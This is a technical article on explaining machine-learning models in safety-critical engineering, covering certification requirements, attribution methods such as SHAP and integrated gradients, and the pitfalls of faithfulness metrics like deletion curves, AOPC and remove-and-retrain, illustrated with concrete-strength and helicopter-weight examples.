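# Measuring machine-learning explanations in safety-critical engineering, and how standards bodies and regulators treat them

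## What an explanation is, and what certification asks for

A machine-learning explanation describes why a trained model gave a particular output, or how its outputs depend on its inputs in general. Engineers use machine-learning models to predict the strength of concrete, to detect faults in power lines and chemical plants, and to estimate quantities that no sensor measures, such as a helicopter's weight at take-off. Many of these models are too large for a person to understand by reading them, so engineers compute explanations to find out what the models rely on. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a model gives its outputs. Many authors also call this interpretability, though some reserve that word for models that a person can read directly.

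Certification is formal confirmation that a product meets its safety requirements. Its methods were developed for machines and software whose designers could give a reason for each part, and they are poorly suited to trained models.

### Formulas, code and trained models

To find the greatest stress in a bending beam, an engineer divides the bending moment by the section modulus, a number that depends only on the cross-section. The formula follows from mechanics. Its assumptions are documented, each symbol stands for something measurable, and anyone can work out that doubling the depth of a rectangular beam cuts the stress to a quarter.

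Hand-written software is backed by a record of its development rather than by a law of nature. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers of critical systems start from requirements, turn them into a design and then into code, and test the parts as they join them together, refining the key safety requirements at every stage. In aviation, the software standard DO-178C calls for tracing each requirement to the code and the code back to the requirements.

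A trained model is developed differently. Developers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collect examples that pair inputs with a known correct output. An algorithm repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the correct ones and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The developers then test the result on examples they held back, and if it falls short they change the data or the form and train again. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, car and rail industries, says that data rather than instructions determine how the finished component behaves. The loop of training and testing also fits poorly with DO-178C and with ARP4754A, its counterpart for whole aircraft systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that both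 standards call for development in documented phases with a gate after each.

Nobody chooses the value of an individual parameter, so it can't be traced to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes CoDANN II, an earlier report on certifying neural networks: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." The same paper treats the outputs of such systems as non-deterministic by design, which overstates the difficulty. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) fix the parameters after training and require the airborne version to reproduce the trained model's output bit for bit, so the same input always gives the same estimated weight.

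The helicopter engineers cannot specify the weight that a given input should produce, because the input is 350 numbers (14 flight parameters at 25 moments) and no formula links them to the answer. They therefore set performance requirements for the average error over many examples. They also store the trained parameters as data, separate from the code, so that retraining doesn't change the code's certification records. They can then trace all of the code to the reasons for it, but still none of the trained parameters.

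### Kinds of explanation

An explanation may be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the whole model. Engineers compute post-hoc explanations after training, for models they cannot interpret directly.

Attributions are among the most widely used. An attribution gives each input a number for its share in one prediction, and the best-known recipe comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among players. Let N be the set of n inputs, and let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the inputs in the subset S are known. The Shapley value of input i, in the form that *Machine learning enabled design of sustainable alloys considering real world constraints* (2026) also uses, is

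$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in output when input i is added to the inputs already known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Suppose a model predicts a concrete's strength as 40 MPa (megapascals) with no inputs, 30 with only the temperature, 36 with only the water content, and 22 with both. Temperature changes the output by −10 if it is added first and by −14 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, −12. The same calculation gives −6 for water content. The two values add up to −18, which is the change from 40 to 22.

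SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is the usual method for applying this to trained models. *Explainable Machine Learning Analysis of Temperature Effects on Mechanical Strength* (Chakma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models of fibre-reinforced concrete built from 1,204 published test records. Averaged over the records, temperature had the largest SHAP values, followed by fine aggregate, superplasticiser and cement. High temperatures mostly lowered the predicted strength. The study's 17 inputs have 131,072 subsets, and software for general models estimates the sum by sampling because there are so many.

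A model needs a number in every input slot, but the formula doesn't specify which values should stand in for inputs that are "not known". These stand-in values are called the reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices, including all zeros, the average of the data and random draws from the training examples, and concludes that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that in a linear model, under one common convention, the Shapley value of an input is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. A different average therefore gives a different explanation of the same prediction.

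LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) computes attributions in another way. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) applies it to a neural network that detects power-system faults from three currents and three voltages. To explain one record, LIME makes 5,000 variants of it by replacing some readings with values drawn from the training data, and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, and the coefficients of that model are the explanation. A variant at distance d from the original gets the weight exp(−d²/σ²) in the fit, so near variants count most. The user chooses the width σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

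Integrated gradients works on models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs, such as neural networks. For a model F, an input x and a reference input x′, the attribution to input i is

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+a(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the reference to the actual input, averages how steeply the output responds to input i along the way, and multiplies that average by how far input i moved. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) compared it with SHAP on a classifier for the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem modelled on a chemical plant. When the cooling water entering the reactor changed temperature, both methods highlighted the reactor temperature, the cooling-water outlet temperature and the cooling-water valve. When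 the composition of a feed stream varied, SHAP ranked compressor work and the separator's cooling-water temperature highest, while integrated gradients gave more weight to the reactor's cooling water and its valve.

A counterfactual explanation has no shares to hand out. It is a changed input, as close as possible to the real one, for which the model would have given a different output. Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks*, define it as the input x′ that minimises

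$$\ell\bigl(o(x'),y'\bigr)+C\,\theta(x',x)$$

where the first term penalises missing the desired output y′ and the second penalises distance from the original input x. In their leak detector, trained models estimate the pressure at each sensor from the readings of the others. The counterfactual shows the operator which readings would have had to differ, and by how much, for the alarm to stay silent. Several different changes may do the job equally well, and the closest one may be physically implausible.

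Concept-based explanations replace raw inputs with terms that engineers already use. Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024), in *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a network that predicts the remaining life of a simulated aircraft engine. It first predicts whether the fan, the compressor and each of two turbines is degraded, then uses those findings to predict the remaining life. An engineer who has inspected the compressor can correct the network's finding about it and get a new estimate. This method needs labelled data on the state of each component, which industry seldom has much of.

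Some models need no separate explanation. In a linear formula each coefficient gives the effect of one input, and a small decision tree is a list of if-then rules. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, note that combining many trees removes this advantage, and that even fully visible equations can behave unexpectedly. Simple models can also be less accurate. On test records, the linear model in the concrete study accounted for 41% of the variation in strength, a single decision tree for 83% and a combination of many trees for 90%. The single tree was harder to read than a small one, because it checked up to ten conditions in a row, which can produce hundreds of rules.

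### The model, the physics and the user

Discussions of explainability often conflate three questions: whether the explanation matches the model, whether the model matches the physics, and whether a person can use the explanation.

Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and the model, and it doesn't depend on whether the model is right. For example, in two of the power-system records, SHAP starts from an average output of 0.445 and the six contributions add up to about −0.45, giving an output of zero, which means "no fault". The arithmetic balances equally well in both, but in one of them there was a fault and the network missed it.

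Whether the model matches the physics depends on the data and the training. In the concrete study, superplasticiser, an additive that makes fresh concrete flow, ranked third among the inputs. Three quarters of the records list 6.6 kg of it per cubic metre or less, but the largest value is 1,030 kg, which looks like a transcription error because a cubic metre of concrete weighs roughly 2,400 kg in total. Chakma and colleagues also replaced zeros with the average of the non-zero values because they took zeros to mean missing data, but some specimens contained no fibres, so their zeros would have been correct. A SHAP ranking can perfectly match a model trained on such records and still pass their errors on to a designer. Palar and colleagues therefore distinguish explainability from validation, the quantitative check of a model against what it is supposed to represent.

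It is easy to confuse evidence about a model with evidence about the system it models. Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP was the more informative method for the feed-stream fault because the variables it ranked highest had departed further from normal operation. That departure is a fact about the plant, and the classifier may well have relied on the other two variables. If it did, integrated gradients gave the more faithful account. Chen and colleagues argue that either aim can be legitimate and that the choice of reference should follow from the aim. In one of their examples, a convention that accounts for correlations in the data attributed importance to body mass index in a mortality model that did not include it. This result is useful to someone studying mortality but misleading to someone auditing the model.

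How useful an explanation is depends on who uses it. In *Interpretability requirements*, a University of York guide, Ward expects developers to need mostly global explanations, for design, and end users to need local ones, for single decisions. It also depends on how much time they have. An accident investigator can study an explanation for weeks, while a remote pilot has to decide at once whether to act on a prediction. Even specialists can misread an explanation. Nanduri and colleagues write that the contributions for the missed fault seem to point towards a fault, when their sum points the other way. McDermid and colleagues add a limit that better charts would not remove, which is that these methods describe how a model reached an output, but the reasons that would justify relying on it lie in decisions people made about data and training.

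### Regulations, standards and certificates

Four kinds of document come up whenever engineers discuss approval.

| Document | Who writes or issues it | What force it has |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A legislature, or an authority using powers the legislature gave it | Binding law |
| Standard | Committees of experts, at bodies such as ISO and IEC (international) or EUROCAE (European aviation) | Voluntary, unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it a condition |
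| Technical specification | Committees at ISO, IEC and similar bodies, where a full standard is not yet ready | Voluntary, and may contain guidance only |
| Certificate | A public authority or an independent body | Confirms that one product or design meets stated requirements |

ISO/IEC TS 6254, on explainability, is a technical specification. Unlike the "technical specifications for interoperability" in European rail, it is not itself binding law.

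Laws tend to state goals and leave the engineering detail to standards. In the EU, a harmonised standard is one cited in the Official Journal. A product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called presumption of conformity. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its requirements. Depending on the product, the manufacturer may carry it out alone or need an independent body.

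The division of labour varies by industry, as Delseny and colleagues describe. In aviation, regulators write high-level safety objectives and recognise detailed industry standards, such as DO-178C, as acceptable means of compliance, which are ways to show that a product meets the objectives. A new car model must pass type approval against national and international rules, but makers adopt the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 voluntarily. In rail, an independent assessor examines the safety case before approval, and the authority relies on the assessor's opinion.

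In any industry, a requirement that a product can pass or fail needs a defined quantity, a procedure for measuring it and a threshold. The helicopter weight estimator has all three. The quantity is the average error as a share of maximum take-off weight. The procedure is to measure it on a test set not used in training, within an operational design domain (the conditions under which the system is specified to work) that sets limits for each of the 14 flight parameters. The threshold is 3%. Valot and colleagues also require the test set to be large enough that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error over the whole domain is within 5% of the measured value, which allows a true error of up to 3.15%.

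A requirement that "the model shall be explainable" has none of these parts. Someone could supply a quantity, such as how far the output moves when a tester removes the inputs with the largest attributions, and could fix the reference input and software settings as the procedure. Setting the threshold is harder. A safety engineer can compare 3% of a ten-tonne helicopter's weight, or 300 kg, with the margins in the flight manual, but has no similar comparison for attributions. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026), which covers rotating machinery, observes that an attribution map has no theoretical reference value, so an expert typically has to judge its physical plausibility by eye. The paper's remedy is to make the model output the fault's characteristic frequency alongside its diagnosis, so that engineers can check that frequency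 against theory.

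## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

An engineer can check an attribution by changing the inputs it ranks highest and measuring how much the model's output changes. If the attribution is faithful, the output should change a lot, and changing the lowest-ranked inputs should affect it less. Most measures of faithfulness are versions of this experiment. They don't require a known correct explanation or a human judge, which is useful in safety work because people may find an explanation convincing even when it misdescribes the model. In *Interpretability evaluation*, a companion to the York guide on requirements, Ward distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its ability to satisfy users, and wants both in safety-related systems.

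Versions of the test differ in which inputs the tester changes, what values replace them, and how the results are combined into one score. Each of these choices can change which explanation scores best.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion and insertion metrics for image classifiers as an alternative to comparing explanations with regions that people had outlined. In the paper's example, a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road it is on. An explanation that highlights the road then describes the classifier correctly but scores lower when compared with an outline of the car.

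For deletion, the tester ranks the inputs by attribution and replaces the top one with its reference value, then the second as well, and so on, running the model after each step. Write f for the model, x for an input with n values, and x₍ₖ₎ for that input after the first k replacements. The deletion curve, rescaled to start at 1 and end at 0, and the area under it are

$$c_k=\frac{f(x_{(k)})-f(x_{(n)})}{f(x)-f(x_{(n)})},\qquad A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{c_{k-1}+c_k}{2}$$

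A good attribution makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues plotted the probability of the predicted class, which already lies between 0 and 1, so they did not need to rescale it.

An invented model of concrete strength, which adds up the effects of its inputs, predicts 50 MPa for the mix under study and 30 MPa for a reference mix. Cement contributes 12 of the 20 MPa difference, age 6 and plasticiser 2. Removing the inputs in that order leaves 20, 8, 2 and 0 MPa of the difference, or 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 after rescaling. The area under the resulting curve is (0.70 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 = 0.33. The reverse order leaves 20, 18, 12 and 0 MPa and has an area of 0.67. No order does better than 0.33 on this mix, so even a perfect attribution scores well above zero.

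For insertion, the tester starts from the reference input and restores the real values, highest-ranked first. The curve should rise early, so a larger area is better. In the concrete example, the insertion curve is the deletion curve upside down, with an area of 0.67 for the good order, so it adds no information. The two curves can give different information only when inputs interact, as they do in most trained models. *Making Sense of Dependence*, a 2022 paper on image explanations, found that deletion favours maps that pick out a few small regions sharply, while insertion favours maps that spread importance more widely. The method introduced in that paper did best on deletion, and RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues published alongside the two measures, did best on insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single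 score, and tests how much that score depends on how the tester alters the image.

Small differences in convention matter more in engineering than in imaging. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) defines deletion as the plain sum of the outputs after each replacement. Dividing that sum by the number of steps gives 0.17 for the rescaled concrete curve, instead of 0.33. For n steps, the gap between the two rules is 1/(2n), which is negligible for an image of 50,000 pixels but large for a model with three inputs. Conventions can also differ on whether a high or a low score is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes text 5% at a time and records how often the predicted class flips, so a higher deletion score is better.

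Some authors plot accuracy over many records instead of the output for one, as *TimeREISE* (2022) does for time-series classifiers. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, object that an attribution explains the score of one class, whereas accuracy depends on the scores of all classes. If the input that most supports the correct class supports a rival class just as strongly, removing it does not change the classification, so the test penalises a correct attribution even when the model is linear.

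Such measures are harder to apply to models that predict a quantity. A classifier's output has a natural direction, because a higher score means more support for the class, but a predicted strength has no such direction, and some inputs, such as high temperature, lower it. If cement contributed +12 MPa to a mix's predicted strength and temperature contributed −12 MPa, the prediction would equal the reference, and the formula above would divide by zero. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) restricts its analysis to outputs with a direction, and notes that extending such measures to other regression problems requires first deciding which changes count in an explanation's favour. An engineer could rank inputs by the size of their contribution and measure the size of the change in the prediction, but would have to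 report doing so, because the scores would no longer be comparable with published ones.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations only select inputs, without giving each a number. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models whose explanations mark the words that mattered, proposed two measures for this case. If R is the set of selected inputs and f is the probability of the predicted class, then

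$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R)$$

where the tester removes R from the first altered input and keeps nothing but R in the second. High comprehensiveness is good, because the model should lose confidence without the words it relied on. Low sufficiency is good, because those words alone should nearly restore the prediction. In the concrete example, selecting only cement gives a comprehensiveness of 12 MPa and a sufficiency of 8, and selecting only plasticiser gives 2 and 18.

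To apply the measures to attributions, the tester must decide how many top-ranked inputs to select. DeYoung and colleagues either took as many words as human annotators marked on average or averaged the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. The averaged form goes by the name AOPC, for area over the perturbation curve. With one step per input it is

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x)-f(x_{(k)})\bigr]$$

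For the good order of the concrete inputs, the average comprehensiveness is (12 + 18 + 20)/3 = 16.7 MPa, or 0.83 of the total difference. This equals one minus the 0.17 computed above, so comprehensiveness averaged in this way measures the same thing as deletion.

Later users have changed the details. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses differences in the logarithm of the probability, over the top one to five words or word fragments in short texts and the top 1 to 5% in long ones. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 both count as 0.69 on that scale, although the second would count as only 0.01 on the original scale.

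A raw score means little without a baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings. On film reviews, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, a simple gradient method 0.142 and a random ranking 0.058. On a set of yes-or-no questions, LIME scored 0.028 and a random ranking 0.000. LIME's low score there could mean that its explanations were poor or that the model's output hardly changes whatever text is removed.

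A random ranking gives a baseline score, but the best possible score also varies between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares two linear models with four on-off inputs. One has the coefficients 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the other 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and both output 1 when every input is on. The exact attributions are the coefficients, so both explanations are perfect. Yet they score 0.75 and 0.90 on comprehensiveness, and 0.50 and 0.35 on sufficiency, where lower is better. The second model scores better on both only because it relies on fewer inputs, so an engineer using these scores to choose between two strength models would be comparing how much each model relies on a few inputs.

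Interactions between inputs also change the best possible score. Removing one of two inputs changes nothing in a model that responds to either, but it is enough to change the output of a model that needs both. In another pair of small models, Edin and colleagues found a best possible comprehensiveness of 0.6 for the "either" model and 0.925 for the "both" model. A machine monitor that raises an alarm when either of two duplicate sensors reads high is an "either" model, so its explanations will score poorly for reasons unrelated to their quality.

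The remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of the inputs could reach and to report where the explanation falls between them:

$$\text{normalised AOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lowest}}{\text{highest}-\text{lowest}}$$

Edin and colleagues tried this on twelve language models. The average ceiling was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first but rather poor for the second. Normalising the scores often changed the ranking of the models but mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within each model. Edin and colleagues also found eleven published studies that had compared raw scores across models.

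Checking all n! orders is impossible for long texts. An approximate search took about a minute for an input of 100 words on a data-centre graphics processor, and about ten minutes for 512, though one dataset needed a search 200 times as wide. Engineering models with few inputs are easier to check because the orders pass through only 2ⁿ different sets of removed inputs. In the fibre-reinforced concrete study, running the model once for each of the 131,072 subsets would give both limits exactly for a record. A threshold on the normalised score would then mean something like "90% of the way from the worst order to the best", though it would still depend on the reference input.

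### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

Deletion and AOPC use nothing but the order of the inputs. An attribution of 12, 6 and 2 gets the same score as one of 12, 11 and 0.1, though a designer deciding whether to add cement or wait longer would care about the difference. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use the numbers themselves. Their tester picks many sets S of the same size, replaces the inputs in each set with reference values x̄, and computes

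$$\operatorname{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{S\to\bar{x}})\Bigr)$$

where φᵢ is the attribution of input i. A value of 1 means that the summed attributions and the changes in output rise and fall together perfectly. With 17 inputs there are 6,188 sets of five, and for images there are far too many to try, so Bhatt and colleagues draw a random sample and accept that the estimate may be inaccurate.

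Correlation ignores scale and constant shifts. In the concrete example, attributions of 12, 6 and 2 score exactly 1, but so do attributions of 6, 3 and 1, which account for only half the difference from the reference mix. Attributions of 112, 106 and 102 also score 1, because every set contains the same number of inputs and the extra 100 per input raises every sum by the same amount. Anyone who reads attributions as megapascals needs a stricter test.

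Infidelity is stricter. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction of how the output will change and average the squared error of that prediction:

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, and the first term is the sum of each attribution multiplied by the change in its input. A lower score is better. If the tester removes one concrete input at a time, each with equal probability, the correct attribution scores zero and the halved attribution scores (36 + 9 + 1)/3 = 15.3 MPa².

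The formula takes attributions per unit of input. Suppose the mix contains 400 kg of cement per cubic metre, the reference mix contains 280 kg, and the model's prediction rises by 0.1 MPa per kilogram. The per-unit attribution is 0.1, and multiplying it by the 120 kg difference gives the correct change of 12 MPa. SHAP reports the total effect, 12 MPa, so a tester who puts that into the formula gets a predicted change of 1,440 MPa. Yeh and colleagues warn that per-unit and total-effect attributions need to be compared separately.

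Their main result identifies the explanation with the lowest infidelity for several choices of I. For tiny changes to single inputs, it is the gradient. For setting one input at a time to zero, it is the change in output that each replacement causes. For zeroing random subsets, weighted in a particular way, it is the Shapley values. The tester's choice of the distribution of changes therefore largely determines which explanation scores best. With a poor choice, almost any explanation can pass. If the only change is to swap the whole mix for the reference, every attribution that adds up to 20 has zero infidelity, including 2 for cement, 6 for age and 12 for plasticiser.

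Testing can be circular, here and with the other measures, because an explanation method may use the same operation as the measure that evaluates it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes RISE as scoring a pixel by the model's average output when that pixel stays visible and random others do not, so RISE rests on the same operation as the measures published with it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions* similarly notes that one method, which zeroes parts of the model's input, should in theory be unbeatable when the test measures changes in probability. Shanklin and colleagues found another case in consumer credit, where researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed a procedure that picks the reasons for refusing a loan by their Shapley contributions. For notices that list a fixed number of reasons, this procedure ranks the possible notices exactly as a weighted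 version of faithfulness correlation would, so an auditor would learn nothing new by evaluating it with that version. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) concludes more generally that such tests measure how closely a method resembles the measure and assume that the measure itself is correct.

### How the reference input changes the ranking

Suppose a second engineer tests the same concrete model on the same mix, but with a reference mix containing 370 kg of cement instead of 280. The reference prediction rises from 30 to 39 MPa, and cement now contributes 3 MPa, while age and plasticiser still contribute 6 and 2. Removing cement, age and plasticiser in that order reduces the 11 MPa gap between the two predictions to 8, 2 and 0 MPa. Removing age first, then cement and plasticiser, reduces it to 5, 2 and 0.

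| Order of removal | Deletion area, reference with 280 kg of cement | Deletion area, reference with 370 kg of cement |
|---|---|---|
| Cement, age, plasticiser | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Age, cement, plasticiser | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Plasticiser, age, cement | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The best explanation under one reference is second best under the other. The other measures also change with the reference. The faithfulness correlation of the attribution 12, 6 and 2 falls from 1 to 0.13 under the new reference, and its infidelity, with one input removed at a time, rises from 0 to 27 MPa².

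Both rankings are correct, but they compare the mix with different references. Cement is the main reason this mix is stronger than one with 280 kg of cement, and age is the main reason it is stronger than one with 370 kg. Problems arise when someone computes an attribution with one reference and tests it with another, which can easily happen if two software packages have different defaults. Sarpong and Commey add that the starting point for insertion and the replacement value for deletion are separate settings, so one evaluation may use two references.

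Picard and colleagues studied how much the ranking of explanation methods depends on the way the tester changes the inputs, starting with a linear model. If the tester replaces inputs with zero, the output changes by the coefficient times the input's value, so methods that rank inputs by this product, such as integrated gradients, score best. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the average change is half the coefficient, whatever the input's value, and Picard and colleagues conclude that methods that report the coefficients alone score best. (Their proof needs a change of sign, because this noise raises the output when the coefficient is positive, but the relevant quantity is still the coefficient alone.) For a concrete mix with 400 kg of cement at 0.1 MPa per kilogram and 5 kg of plasticiser at 0.4 MPa per kilogram, cement is the more important input when the tester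 uses zeros, and plasticiser is when the tester adds noise.

Picard and colleagues then scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with a standard image classifier. The deletion rankings changed greatly depending on whether the replacement was noise, a constant, a local average or a filtered version of the image. Insertion rankings were steadier. Earlier work had suggested that insertion minus deletion would be stable too, but they found it as unstable as deletion once they included replacements that remove more of the image's information. A 2026 paper that reports the combined score still has to state which replacement it used.

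Engineers often have a sensible reference, for example the standard mix a designer would otherwise specify or the readings of a healthy machine, which gives them an advantage over people who work with photographs. Bhatt and colleagues list the more usual options, such as the average of the training data or an input for which the output is about zero, but these may not correspond to anything an engineer would build.

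### Inputs the model never saw

Even a sensible reference can produce unrealistic inputs, because after each replacement the altered record combines values from the real mix with values from the reference. A high-strength mix with little water needs plasticiser to flow well enough for workers to place it. If the tester removes the plasticiser but keeps the low water content, the model receives a mix that nobody would make and no laboratory has tested. A reference of zeros is worse, because removing the water leaves a dry powder. The model still predicts a strength, but there is no basis in the training data for trusting it.

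The output may then fall because the input mattered to the prediction, or because the altered record is so strange that the model behaves erratically. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* points out that the usual removal measures do not check for the second cause.

Wang and Wang showed that this problem can make random choice look like a better explanation than Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the internal activity of an image network. They blacked out pixels in photographs and compared several rankings, including Grad-CAM, with random removal. At first, random removal lowered the classifier's output faster than Grad-CAM did, which the test counts as a better explanation. Random removal leaves isolated black dots, whereas Grad-CAM removes connected patches, and the other rankings that did well also produced scattered dots. Wang and Wang then used Grad-CAM to choose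 a region and removed random pixels inside it, which scored better than either method alone. The output had been responding to both the importance of the pixels and the strangeness of the dots, and the score could not separate them.

Unfamiliar images affect insertion most, because it starts from an input with no real content. *Making Sense of Dependence* preferred deletion for this reason. Picard and colleagues measured the effect by using the network's internal representations to compare each altered image with its nearest neighbour in the data. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike any in the data, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion's more consistent rankings are therefore weak evidence in its favour, since it rewards the methods that return the network to familiar images fastest. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) found that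 even blank black images can produce high confidence. It concludes that a high insertion score shows only that the retained pixels are enough to drive the output along that one path from reference to image.

Petsiuk and colleagues knew of the problem in 2018, writing that an oval region on a plain background might lead a classifier to report a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image, which raised the scores of all methods. For deletion they used a constant grey, because a good classifier can infer what small blurred patches contained from their surroundings.

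The same doubt applies to some poor results for well-known methods. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reports that SHAP's average insertion score over a range of datasets was lower than a random ranking's. The test replaced inputs with random draws from a standard normal distribution, which ignores every relationship between inputs. SHAP may have ranked the inputs badly, or the classifiers may have responded oddly to the impossible records these replacements created.

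Checking that each value is within its permitted range would catch only some unrealistic flight records, because every parameter of the helicopter weight estimator can be within its limits while the combination of values is one that no flight produces.

### Retraining and conditional sampling

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, in 2018 to deal with unfamiliar inputs. The tester computes attributions for every record in the training and test data and replaces the top share t of the inputs in each record, say the top 30%. A new model then learns from the altered training data, and the tester measures its accuracy on the altered test data. The score for that share is

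$$\text{ROAR}(t)=\text{acc}(f,D)-\text{acc}(f_t,D_t)$$

where D and f are the original data and model, and D_t and f_t the altered data and the model trained on them. The new model has met the replacement values in training, so they no longer surprise it. If accuracy still falls sharply, the attribution had found inputs whose information the rest of the data cannot supply.

ROAR takes a lot of computing time because, as Wang and Wang note, every change in the number of removed pixels requires a new model. Testing five explanation methods at nine removal shares, with five repetitions each, takes 225 training runs. That is manageable for a tree-based model of 1,204 concrete specimens but a heavy computing load for a large vision network. DeYoung and colleagues describe AOPC as similar in concept to ROAR, except that it re-uses the existing model.

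A more awkward problem is that ROAR tests models other than the one under review. Suppose two temperature sensors sit on the same bearing and the original model uses only sensor A, so a faithful attribution ranks A first. When the tester removes A and retrains, the new model learns to use sensor B, accuracy hardly falls, and the faithful attribution scores poorly. The replacement values can also reveal the answer. If an attribution method always removes sensor 3 for one fault and sensor 7 for another, the new model can identify the fault from which sensor shows the replacement value. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common framework for faithfulness measures because it intervenes on the model itself. This is a strong objection for a product whose parameters the developer has frozen before approval. ROAR can still help a team choose sensors or find redundant inputs, because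 those tasks concern the data.

Conditional sampling keeps the original model and makes the replacements realistic instead. The tester fills the removed set R with values drawn from those that would plausibly accompany the remaining inputs, and averages the output:

$$f(x_{\setminus R})=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_{\bar{R}}=x_{\bar{R}}\bigr]$$

where R̄ is the set of inputs that remain. A sampler that has learnt how concrete mixes are put together would not combine a low water content with no plasticiser. To know what is plausible, however, it needs a second model of how all the inputs vary together, for every possible set of removed inputs. With 17 inputs and 1,204 records the data for that are thin, and any error in the second model becomes an error in the score.

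Realistic replacements also tend to put back the information that the tester meant to remove. If a mix contains 400 kg of cement, the sampler might estimate about 390 kg from the rest of the mix. Removing cement would then lower the prediction by only about 1 MPa, and cement would look unimportant even though the model relies on it heavily. Picard and colleagues describe an image classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. When the tester deletes the snow, an image generator fills the gap with more snow, based on the rest of the image.

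Insertion has the opposite problem. When the tester inserts one known value, the sampler adjusts all the others to match. An input that the model never uses can therefore appear to drive the output, as body mass index did in the example from Chen and colleagues.

Picard and colleagues conclude that current replacements that depend on the image are not trustworthy enough for evaluation. Among the fixed replacements, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. They propose computing a reference image for each model that brings the signals entering its last layer to zero, and report a better compromise between removing information and keeping images realistic. This is less appealing for a model of concrete mixes, because the resulting "empty" mix might be impossible to make and would differ each time the model was retrained.

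### Randomising the parameters

The parameter-randomisation check, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests an explanation without removing parts of the input. Until then, researchers had judged image explanations largely by eye. The tester replaces the model's trained parameters with random numbers, progressively through the network, and computes the explanation again. The randomised model has lost what it learnt, so its explanation should look different. If the explanation stays much the same, the method is probably responding to the input alone, as a program that traces the edges in a photograph would. In a companion check, the tester trains the model on randomly shuffled labels.

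*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* turns the comparison into a number, the rank correlation between the two sets of attributions. If dᵢ is the difference between the ranks of input i before and after randomisation, and there are no ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A tester hopes for a value near 0, and a value near 1 is a warning. The check takes a lot of computation for slow explanation methods, and the paper reports results for 100 of its 1,000 images.

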